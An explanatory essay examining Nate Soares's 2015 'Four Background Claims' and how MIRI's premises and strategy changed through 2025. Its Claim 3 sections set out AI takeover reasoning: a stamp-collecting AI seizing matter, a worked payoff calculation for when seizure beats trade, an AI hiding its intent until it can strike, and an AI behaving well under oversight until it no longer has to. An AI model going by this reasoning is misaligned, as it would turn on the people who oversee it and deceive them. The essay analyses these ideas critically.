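# Nate Soares's "Four Background Claims": the premises behind MIRI's mission

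## What the essay says and how it has been used

*Four Background Claims* is a short essay by Nate Soares, published on July 24, 2015, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers worked on the mathematics of making future AI systems safe. Their stated mission at the time was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI, once created, "has a positive impact." Soares sets out the premises behind his view that this mission was important. Roughly, he argues that people have a general ability to solve problems, that machines could come to have far more of it, that such machines would shape the future, and that the result would not be good unless somebody worked to make it good.

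Soares had led MIRI for less than eight weeks when he published the essay. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) recounts that he worked at Google, attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and then wrote a dozen papers in about a year as a research fellow. His predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, left for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser (2015) reports in *June 2015 Newsletter* that the board backed Soares unanimously.

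The essay was the fifth of thirteen explanatory posts that accompanied MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the essay's subject the year before, and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, was giving out $10 million in research grants. MIRI (2015) set targets from $250,000, enough to add up to three people to a research team of five, to $6 million, enough for several teams working on the problem from different angles. Soares (2015) reports in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, MIRI's best result to that date. He was writing the essay for prospective donors, which partly explains why it is so brief.

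### The claims and their format

The four claims, in wording close to Soares's own, are these:

1. Humans have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals in many different domains.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, the decisions of those systems will shape the future.
4. Highly intelligent AI systems will not be beneficial by default.

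For each claim, Soares explains what it means, gives an "alternative view" and a "short response", says why the claim matters, and names a text for further reading. The alternative to Claim 1 is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, and the economist Robin Hanson has defended versions of this view. Soares gives three alternatives to Claim 2: that brains do something no computer can, that the algorithms of intelligence are too complex for people to program for many centuries, and that humans are already near the physical limit. The critic of Claim 3 expects a competitive world to keep any machine in check, and the critic of Claim 4 expects smarter machines to be kinder, much as people have grown more peaceful. This format lets a newcomer quickly see where the disagreements lie, but Soares chooses which opposing views to present, and Hanson is the only opponent he names.

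Soares uses "intelligence" to mean the problem-solving ability in Claim 1. He admits that this is not a formal definition, and says that having one would make intelligence easier to program. His usage includes neither consciousness nor goodness. He considers it irrelevant whether computers can have inner experience, unless the lack of it would somehow stop people from building problem-solving machines. Leaving out goodness makes Claim 4 at least open to argument. Readers who count wisdom or decency as part of intelligence will find the claim absurd, because to them a highly intelligent machine is decent by definition.

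### How the premises fit together

Claims 1 to 3 together imply that AI matters, which any AI enthusiast could accept. Soares states this conclusion in those words under Claim 2, where his reason is that machines designed for scientific and technological work could improve the world at an unprecedented pace. These three claims give no reason against building such machines as fast as possible. Claim 4 adds that good results require solving technical problems beyond making AI more capable. If that is right, capability research alone is not enough, and somebody has to work on those problems too.

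MIRI's own history, which it recounts in a January 2024 strategy update, shows how much the essay's practical conclusion depends on that last premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The founders in effect accepted Claims 2 and 3 but denied Claim 4, and they drew the opposite practical conclusion from the essay's. Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

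Each claim builds on the ones before it, so doubts about them compound. Suppose a reader gives Claim 1 a probability of 0.9 and, assuming the earlier claims are true in each case, gives Claims 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.40. This reader finds each claim likely given the earlier ones, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the four is false. Soares doesn't assign probabilities himself, but he calls Claim 3 the most uncertain of the four because it depends on whether an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. He still expects the answer to be a clear "yes".

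Claim 4 concerns what happens without extra work, which MIRI existed to do, so 0.40 is not a probability of disaster either. In 2015, Soares wanted donors to conclude that more researchers should study the problem. A figure of 0.40 is more than enough to support that conclusion, and 0.04 might be enough.

The four claims leave out some premises that the conclusion needs, including one about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. Soares writes that MIRI's researchers tend to lack strong beliefs about the timing, though he expects human-equivalent AI "likely within a century", barring catastrophe. A donor who took that to mean ninety years could accept all four claims and still reasonably give to malaria nets instead. Soares and his colleagues discussed urgency elsewhere in the fundraiser series, in posts on why to give now and on how AI might accelerate AI research.

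The premises also give no reason to think that research in 2015 could help with machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Soares raises this question in his opening lines but leaves it for his next post, *MIRI's Approach*, which came out three days later. There he asks which problems would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. In his example, the programmers have a computer the size of Jupiter and only want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. They still couldn't write the program, because nobody knows how to make a machine's model of the world open to inspection, so that the program can find the carbon atoms in a predicted future and count the diamonds. He argues that theory of this kind has been useful before. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, 46 years before the program Deep Blue could beat a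 world champion in practice.

Soares concedes that this way of finding useful problems is the controversial part of his case. He had already responded to an objection to it in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that June. A participant pointed out that AI developers might succeed by trial and error, which would make MIRI's theory irrelevant, or might use MIRI's ideas to build something dangerous sooner. Soares answered that he could see only two kinds of path to a good outcome: building an aligned AI from scratch, or achieving "very large amounts of global coordination". Both looked hard to him, but the technical path looked slightly more promising. To keep that path open, he accepted the risk that MIRI's results might bring powerful AI closer.

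The last gap is in the essay's final sentence, where Soares writes that superintelligent systems will have either an extremely positive impact or an extremely negative one. Claim 4 does not imply this, because "not beneficial by default" is compatible with a mixed or mildly disappointing result. Claim 3 implies that the impact will be large, but a large impact can be partly good and partly bad. To rule out these intermediate outcomes, Soares needs something like the "fragility of value" thesis from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. According to that thesis, an AI with 90 percent of the right values does not produce 90 percent of the good, just as dialing nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. Soares points readers to Yudkowsky's post as related reading but does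 not include the thesis among his premises.

### A course reading

The essay's steadiest readers were students. Richard Ngo compiled the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an eight-week introductory course on AI alignment for discussion groups of four to six people. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence.) The 2022 version lists the essay first among the core readings for Week 1 and allows 15 minutes for it. Perrin Walker of the narration service TYPE III AUDIO also recorded the essay for the course.

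Ngo used the essay to outline the argument and added other texts that supply much of what it lacks, including most of the evidence. The essay gives no date for highly capable AI systems, so Week 1 includes Holden Karnofsky's summary of a forecast, based on computing power, that they will probably arrive within four decades. According to a note beside the essay, the next two weeks cover Claims 3 and 4 in more detail, and the second half of the course turns to technical proposals. One of the discussion prompts for Week 1 is about the most plausible ways in which the prediction of transformative AGI could turn out false.

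### MIRI's lists of premises, 2013 to 2025

Soares's list is one of several that MIRI has issued. Yudkowsky's five theses came before it, and MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* followed in 2016. In 2017 Soares gave a talk at Google centered on "four key propositions", which he published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In February 2025 MIRI put a new introduction, *The Problem*, on its website, and that August reposted it on the forum LessWrong.

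| List | Premises | Practical conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Five theses (2013) | A smart enough AI can improve itself to very high levels; almost any goal can go with high intelligence; most goals lead to the same subgoals; human values are complex; human values are fragile | Start foundational research early; give a careful project a lead over careless ones |
| Four background claims (2015) | Humans have general intelligence; AI could far exceed it; such AI would shape the future; it would not be beneficial by default | Do technical safety research |
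| Why AI Safety? (2016) | The tasks people give AI will not quite match what they want; the mismatch creates catastrophic conflicts; AI can gain a decisive advantage; its timing is hard to predict and progress may speed up | Prioritize early alignment research |
| Google talk (2017) | Goals and capabilities are independent; most goals lead to adversarial subgoals; capability gains will be large and rapid; alignment is difficult | Make solutions a priority for the field |
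| The Problem (2025) | AI will not stop at human level; superintelligence will very likely be goal-directed; it will very likely have the wrong goals; wrong goals would be lethal; an aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe | Halt progress toward superintelligence worldwide |

Only the 2015 essay treats general intelligence as a separate premise. A year later, MIRI had moved it into the preamble of *Why AI Safety?* as a definition. In the Google talk, Soares instead speaks of automating scientific and technological innovation, and *The Problem* opens with the AI companies' stated goal of building systems general enough to do anything a human can. Once whole companies were trying to build general AI, readers presumably needed less persuading that general intelligence was a real thing. On a later page summarizing the 2015 series, MIRI restates claim 3 more sharply, as a "dominant advantage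 over humans".

Most of the additions concern Claim 4. In 2016 MIRI split it into two claims, one about a mismatch between the AI's objectives and ours, and one about a catastrophic conflict that follows from it. In the Google talk, Soares connects the two through instrumental convergence, the idea that staying operational and acquiring resources will usually help a capable system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Yudkowsky's list already included this idea, so Soares was restoring it more than adding it. It partly fills a gap in the 2015 essay by explaining how a difference in goals becomes a contest over resources.

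Goal-directedness became a separate item more recently. In 2015 Soares took it for granted, describing a machine that predicts outcomes, ranks them and acts to bring about the ones that rank highest. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues for it because solving problems over a long time horizon is, in its view, essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A critic can now reject that claim without rejecting anything else on the list. The fifth item on the 2025 list is a recommendation, while the others are predictions. In 2013 Yudkowsky had kept "purely factual questions" separate from the strategy that followed from them.

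### From research to a halt

MIRI's premises changed much less than the conclusion it drew from them. In 2015 the institute specialized almost entirely in technical research. By 2025 it was calling for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what goes into building it.

The explanation lies mostly in what the four claims leave out. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had begun three years earlier had "largely failed". In its January 2024 update, MIRI said it was putting policy and communication ahead of research because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about governments. Politicians and the public had responded to the arguments better than expected after the release of ChatGPT, and an article by Yudkowsky calling for a moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*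 magazine's site for a week. The four claims also give no date for AGI, but when MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast was nine years. Of the two paths in Soares's 2015 forum answer, MIRI had given up on the technical one, at least for the time being, and taken the other. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change".

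A halt does need stronger premises than a research program, because the world goes without the benefits Soares described under Claim 2 for as long as the halt lasts. MIRI acknowledges this loss in its 2024 update, which says that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy". But MIRI has also grown more confident in the danger as its demands have grown. According to *The Problem*, its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. For four equally likely steps to have a combined probability of 0.9, each needs a probability of about 0.97, and including the steps that lead from "not beneficial" to "extinct" would raise that requirement further. A donor with the earlier credences of 0.9 and 0.7 could have happily funded MIRI's research in 2015 and still be unwilling to support a halt.

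According to a note to the 2024 update, one MIRI staff member also dissented, arguing that research remained the institute's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that regulators would need technical work on safety standards. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research.

MIRI has kept to the new course. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. MIRI now writes on its website that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares, who is now MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity does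 not have ten years left. The decade in which he has not added to this retirement account began within about a year of the essay's publication.

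## Claims 1 and 2: general intelligence, and machines that exceed it

Claims 1 and 2 concern whether superintelligence is possible, so MIRI's 2015 research program and its present campaign for a halt both depend on them. Soares's evidence for Claim 1 is that people readily master fields that were foreign to their ancestors. In *Why AI Safety?*, MIRI argues similarly that humans did not evolve separate modules for theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery, so the fairly small set of adaptations that separates humans from chimpanzees must account for all three.

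Soares infers from humans' versatility that it has a compact cause, and he uses this inference to explain why Claim 1 matters. If a key part of general intelligence evolved in a few million years, he writes, there may be "a relatively short list of key insights" that would let engineers build it. He thinks general intelligence presumably consists of several interacting faculties rather than one. Together, they make people far more adaptable than chimpanzees.

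### Modules or a compact cause

Robin Hanson accepts the fact but disputes the inference. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias, he defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He thinks evolution filled the brain with well-honed modules and most tasks use many of them. This would explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If arithmetic and chess share many modules, a person in whom those modules happen to be good will be good at both, even if the quality of each module varies independently.

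Hanson can also explain the surgeons' skill. He thinks human modules differ only slightly from those of other primates, but enough to let people pass innovations on to one another. On this view, a surgeon owes much of her skill to techniques accumulated over generations. This is a better rival to Soares's explanation than the "disparate modules" view in the essay, because it predicts that people will master unfamiliar fields. But the ability to learn the techniques of almost any field is itself rather general.

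Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, though he guessed that software might need centuries to rival human abilities. He therefore disagrees with the essay's imagined critic, who concludes that computers will never become significantly more useful. He objects to the idea of a shortcut, because he thinks a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules and so there is no single place to improve it.

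In a 2008 debate, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson had illustrated this with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough to pull far ahead, his team should have done so. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

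The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* explains how the speed of progress depends on which side of this dispute is right. If intelligence comes mostly from one algorithm, improving it in one domain improves it in many, and progress can compound. Progress should be much slower if intelligence is an ensemble of narrow problem-solvers, because each new domain then takes fresh learning. The post's evidence from the brain is mixed. Damage to one region can destroy a person's ability to recognize faces while leaving object recognition intact, which looks like specialization. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. A general learning process could produce specialized circuits, so finding them in adults does not settle the question.

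### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued over whether humans are general at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at by machine standards because they lack the memory to search through enough lines of play. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cope with every computable environment. Hassabis called the brain general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering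 had invented chess.

LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right about that, and Hassabis's "in theory" standard is too easy to meet, because a home computer from 1985 could also run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory.

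But this exchange doesn't refute Claim 1, because Soares compares humans with chimpanzees, not with the set of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The goal they propose for the field, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and learn useful tasks that people can't. This is close to superintelligence. LeCun's chess example even supports Claim 2, because if the best human player in history is bad at chess, humans are not near the highest possible level of ability.

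They do disagree with MIRI about what the most capable systems will look like. For a given budget, they expect a system that concentrates on one domain to outperform a system that spreads its resources over many. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein shapes. They would rather have engineers combine the best available specialized systems than build a single general one.

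### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, raise a different problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They accept that it can be more or less general, but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, while a person scores 60 and 80. If mathematics counts for half the total, the person wins by 70 to 60, but if it counts for four fifths, the machine wins by 78 to 64. We can't work out the correct weighting from facts about the machine or the person, and real comparisons involve a vast number of abilities.

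The objection undermines claims that intelligence is growing exponentially or that a machine is "twice as smart" as a person, since both require measuring intelligence as a single quantity. It is less damaging to Claim 2. A machine that beats every human at every task on a list comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so the comparison needs no common scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen across virtually all tasks. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make.

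"General intelligence" covers three ideas: that humans are versatile, that their versatility has a compact cause, and that all minds fit on one scale. Of these, the later claims need only the first, plus the possibility that a machine could be more versatile than we are. A compact cause would make fast progress more likely, which affects when superintelligence arrives and whether one project could become far more capable than the others. The second question is part of Claim 3, so someone who shares Hanson's view can accept Claim 2 and still doubt Claim 3. None of the claims requires a single scale, although phrases such as "smarter-than-human" suggest one.

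### Are brains special, or too complicated?

Soares considers three reasons to doubt Claim 2. The first is that brains might do something no computer can, which would make the claim false. He replies that brains are physical systems and that, if certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold, a computer can in principle reproduce the input and output of any physical system. The original thesis, from the 1930s, is that a simple idealized computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Soares's argument depends on a stronger version that covers physics, and even if that version is true, the computer could be hopelessly slow. His better reply follows from his definition of intelligence, which leaves out inner experience.

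A critic might instead accept that a computer could have general intelligence but expect the algorithms to be too complex to program for many centuries. Soares replies that the genus *Homo* split off only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection, so whatever sets humans apart can't be extremely complicated. Most of the building blocks must already have existed in our ape ancestors. The intelligence of dolphins suggests to him that they go back even further, to the mouse-sized ancestor that dolphins share with us. The critic would then have to say that mouse-level intelligence will take centuries to replicate, which Soares finds hard to believe given the progress of AI.

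*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a serious objection to arguments of this kind. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Everyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve would still live on a planet where it appeared. We would therefore observe that humans evolved whether intelligence is easy or almost impossible to evolve.

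How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved, so that fact favors neither easy nor hard evolution. The rival approach adds the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. It favors easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that readers may dislike settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

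Under the self-sampling assumption, other details of natural history become important. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all later developed learning, memory and tool use. Our existence didn't require this, so the path from simple nervous systems to crow-level intelligence was probably not very hard. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, the last step from animal to human intelligence may be the hard one, or the shared ancestor may have happened to have a kind of brain that could be extended.

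The timing of human evolution gives a further clue. Imagine burglars who each have one hour to open several locks by guessing, and suppose we hear only about those who succeed. In these cases, each very hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, because a burglar who got stuck on one would have run out of time. Evolution also had limited time, since the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. If human evolution involved several steps that would normally take longer than Earth's habitable lifetime, those steps should be spread widely over its history. If there were seven such steps and the last produced humans, the chance that any of the other six also fell within the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is only about 0.8 percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in that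 period.

Soares's argument limits how much could have changed in 2.8 million years, but even one small change can be very hard to find. A burglar could spend centuries guessing a twelve-digit combination, even though it is short. Soares writes that the evidence "strongly implies" that the difference is not extremely complicated. He may be right about that without having shown that engineers could find it.

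Engineers couldn't have built AI by simulating evolution on the computers of the time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer performed about 10¹⁶. Concluding that AI was feasible therefore required separate evidence that engineers could find shortcuts.

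Since 2015, developers have built versatile systems by training large neural networks, which is not quite what Soares expected. He thought people would come to "comprehend" intelligence and program it into machines. *The Problem*, also from MIRI, stresses that modern AI systems are "grown" and that engineers can't explain why one makes a given choice. This gives some support to both Soares and Hanson. The learning methods are compact compared with the range of skills they produce, but the systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which already contains many small insights.

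### Are humans near the peak?

The third doubt is that physics doesn't allow machines to be much more intelligent than humans. Soares would find it as surprising if humans were perfectly designed reasoners as if airplanes could not fly faster than birds. MIRI later added the biological example that the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, because it can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. An AI developer, by contrast, can sometimes get ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

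Soares relies most on an argument about speed. It seems physically possible to simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal pace, and he finds it hard to believe that a team running 1,000 times faster wouldn't outperform the same team at normal speed. Some people reply that researchers would still have to wait for experiments, which would limit the speedup. If a share *w* of research time is spent on waiting that can't be shortened, and everything else goes *s* times faster, the work as a whole goes 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster.

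| Share of time that is fixed waiting | Overall gain if thought is 1,000 times faster | Overall gain if thought is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 909 times |

Soares's modest conclusion holds in every row, since even a twofold gain beats the normal-speed team. But a little waiting removes most of the advantage, and after that faster thought barely helps. MIRI concedes in *The Problem* that a civilization that thinks 10,000 times faster will not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is 100 times faster won't let you shop for groceries 100 times faster. Yet just before this, MIRI claims that a superintelligence would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week, which assumes no waiting. With 1 percent waiting, it would make a little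 under two years of progress per week, and with 10 percent, about ten weeks of progress per week.

MIRI answers that clever researchers can reduce the waiting. Designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because every test is expensive, and a fast enough mind could do all its work that way. It could also favor very small machines or microorganisms, which allow faster experiments. This is reasonable, but how much waiting remains will depend on the field. Mathematicians hardly have to wait for the physical world, while a doctor testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years has to wait a long time.

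### The evidence by late 2026

In 2015 Soares expected human-equivalent AI "likely within a century". The most striking evidence since then comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge steered the search toward a setting where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof shows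 that AI can contribute decisively at the very top of a human field, though not that Claude could have done it alone.

Ordinary paid work has proved harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to audio production. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The highest acceptance rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent the following July, when Claude Fable 5 led, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026). 新智元 also reports that, unlike in programming, projects that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. That makes human effort a poor guide to how difficult a project is for AI, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

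The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that computers will never acquire any generality. General-purpose models now contribute to research mathematics and complete some whole freelance jobs. But their abilities are uneven, and no public model is yet much better than any human across all domains. MIRI expected weak AI systems to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", so this unevenness doesn't count against its case. But it makes "human-equivalent" a poor milestone for a forecast. In the same month that Claude helped settle a question that mathematicians had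 failed to answer for 167 years, its newest public version fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees.

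## Claim 3: whether highly intelligent AI would shape the future

The heading of Claim 3 is a much weaker claim than the one Soares defends beneath it. According to the heading, the decisions of highly intelligent AI systems will shape the future. Far simpler programs already do this in a small way when they decide who gets a loan. In the text MIRI published under this heading, Soares argues that an AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or position large enough to let its holder prevail over everyone else. The "dominant advantage" in MIRI's later restatement is somewhere in between, because machines could have it as a group even if none of them could defeat the other machines.

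The three readings of Claim 3 are influence, decisive advantage and dominance. Most critics of the claim accept the influence reading and reject decisive advantage. Soares uses the claim to argue that people should study whatever will have great leverage over the future, and the influence reading is enough to support that argument. MIRI's later forecast of extinction requires at least the dominance reading.

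Soares is less sure of decisive advantage than of anything else on his list, and he says it might go to a system's operators. Two sentences later he writes that superintelligent machines will probably determine much of the future, which doesn't follow if the operators are in charge. A government that used an obedient AI to disarm its rivals would have a decisive advantage, but the government would make the decisions that shaped the future.

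### When taking pays more than trading

Soares imagines an AI system that collects stamps. At first it would probably earn money and buy them. If it later gained a strong technological lead, it might build nanomachines and turn as much matter as it could into stamps, including dirt, money and people. The example illustrates the principle that a selfish agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than taking what it wants would, after costs. Claim 4 addresses why anyone would end up with such a machine.

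To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose trade yields 10, a successful seizure yields 100, a failed one loses 50, and fighting uses up 5 either way. If the chance of success is *p*, seizure yields 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 5 on average, which simplifies to 150*p* − 55. That exceeds 10 when *p* is above 65/150, or about 43 percent. Doubling each quantity in turn moves the threshold as follows.

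| Change | Seizure pays above this chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Trade yields 20 | 50% |
| Successful seizure yields 200 | 26% |
| Failure costs 100 | 57.5% |
| Fighting costs 10 | 47% |

A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, in which success is nearly certain and losses from fighting are close to zero. Punishment then no longer deters an attack. Raising the penalty for failure from 50 to 1,000 raises the chance of winning above which attacking is the better choice to 92 percent, but a system that is 99 percent sure of winning still does better by attacking. Trade would have to yield at least 95 to make seizure unprofitable even for a system that is certain to win.

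The calculation also treats seizure as a choice between now and never. But a patient system could trade while it was weak and wait for its chances to improve, so years of peaceful trade would be weak evidence of what it would do later. In *The Problem*, MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike. A system that expects its owners to replace it has less reason to wait. If continued trade would bring it nothing, the threshold falls to 37 percent.

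Soares points out that conflicts between human groups have often ended with the technologically superior side dominating the other. Many possible technologies remain undeveloped, and people coordinate more slowly than distributed software could. A machine that outperformed people at science could develop those technologies first and extend its lead by copying itself, improving its own software, acquiring hardware or manipulating people. MIRI later compared a conflict between humans and such a machine to an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one. The size of the machine's lead would depend partly on how much research time is spent waiting for experiments.

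MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook. Russell compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than we do. But chess players start with equal forces, and even the best chess program can't win if it starts with only its king. An AI system would start out dependent on computers that people own and electricity that people supply. The steps on Soares's list are ways to end that dependence, and greater intelligence makes them more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it.

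### Comparative advantage and the horses

Soares's imagined critic expects competition to force machines to work with us. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a well-known argument in economics, seems to support this. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design. If the person does a repair in exchange for 3 designs, both are better off.

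This shows that trade with a much weaker partner can be worth something, but not that it is worth more than seizure. In the earlier example, the system was already gaining 10 from trade when force became the better option. MIRI makes the same reply and adds that once people had automobiles, they stopped "trading" with horses, replaced them, and turned the surplus into glue.

Horses make an odd example, because they never owned anything and so never traded. They better illustrate another danger, that a worker's output can become worth less than the worker's upkeep. Suppose another copy of the AI costs $1 an hour to run and does 10 repairs in that time. Each repair then costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that. A person who does 2 repairs an hour therefore earns 20 cents. Ricardo's law still holds, but the person can't live on that income. Unlike horses, people can own shares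 in the machines that replace them, which protects them as long as somebody enforces their property rights.

### Many services, or power that people withhold

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler doubts that a single system has to end up so far ahead. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further AI. A superhuman translation system would need broad knowledge of the world, but its task would end with the translated text. If many organizations improve such services step by step, each system will exist alongside others of similar ability, which together will be more capable than it is.

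Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are abilities that are enormous by today's standards, from "superpowers", a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An agent has a superpower only if its ability in some strategic area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Soares moves rather quickly from the first to the second. He infers that a machine that outperforms people at science could gain an advantage over humanity, but the inference is much weaker if humanity has similar machines on its side.

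Drexler thinks people could keep it that way if they prepared. AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations that favored the attackers. People would deploy the best defenses before they needed them, along with constant surveillance for physical threats. This would lower an aggressor's chance of success. The plan requires that the defending systems not join the attack, but Drexler considers collusion among AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt.

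Drexler concedes that rapid progress could open wide gaps between competitors if one developer kept the tools driving it to itself. Soares has this situation in mind, so the two disagree mainly about how likely it is. Even in Drexler's prepared world, people would depend on machines they couldn't match for their safety. Drexler gives good reasons to doubt decisive advantage, but weaker reasons to doubt dominance.

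In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing but deny that its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, must increase too. Soares credits human intelligence with our refrigerators, cars and cities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that our ancestors had much the same brains but no refrigerators because they lacked our accumulated knowledge and tools, and that people can decide which tools an AI gets.

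Narayanan and Kapoor suggest many controls, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They argue that businesses will want such controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also expect people to give machines responsibility gradually. No one would trust a robot with a factory if it had shoplifted when told to fetch paperclips quickly. That would weed out clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well until it no longer had to would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

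They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it would be much harder for an AI system to gain an advantage by manipulating people, though it could still try to gain one through hardware, copies of itself or faster science.

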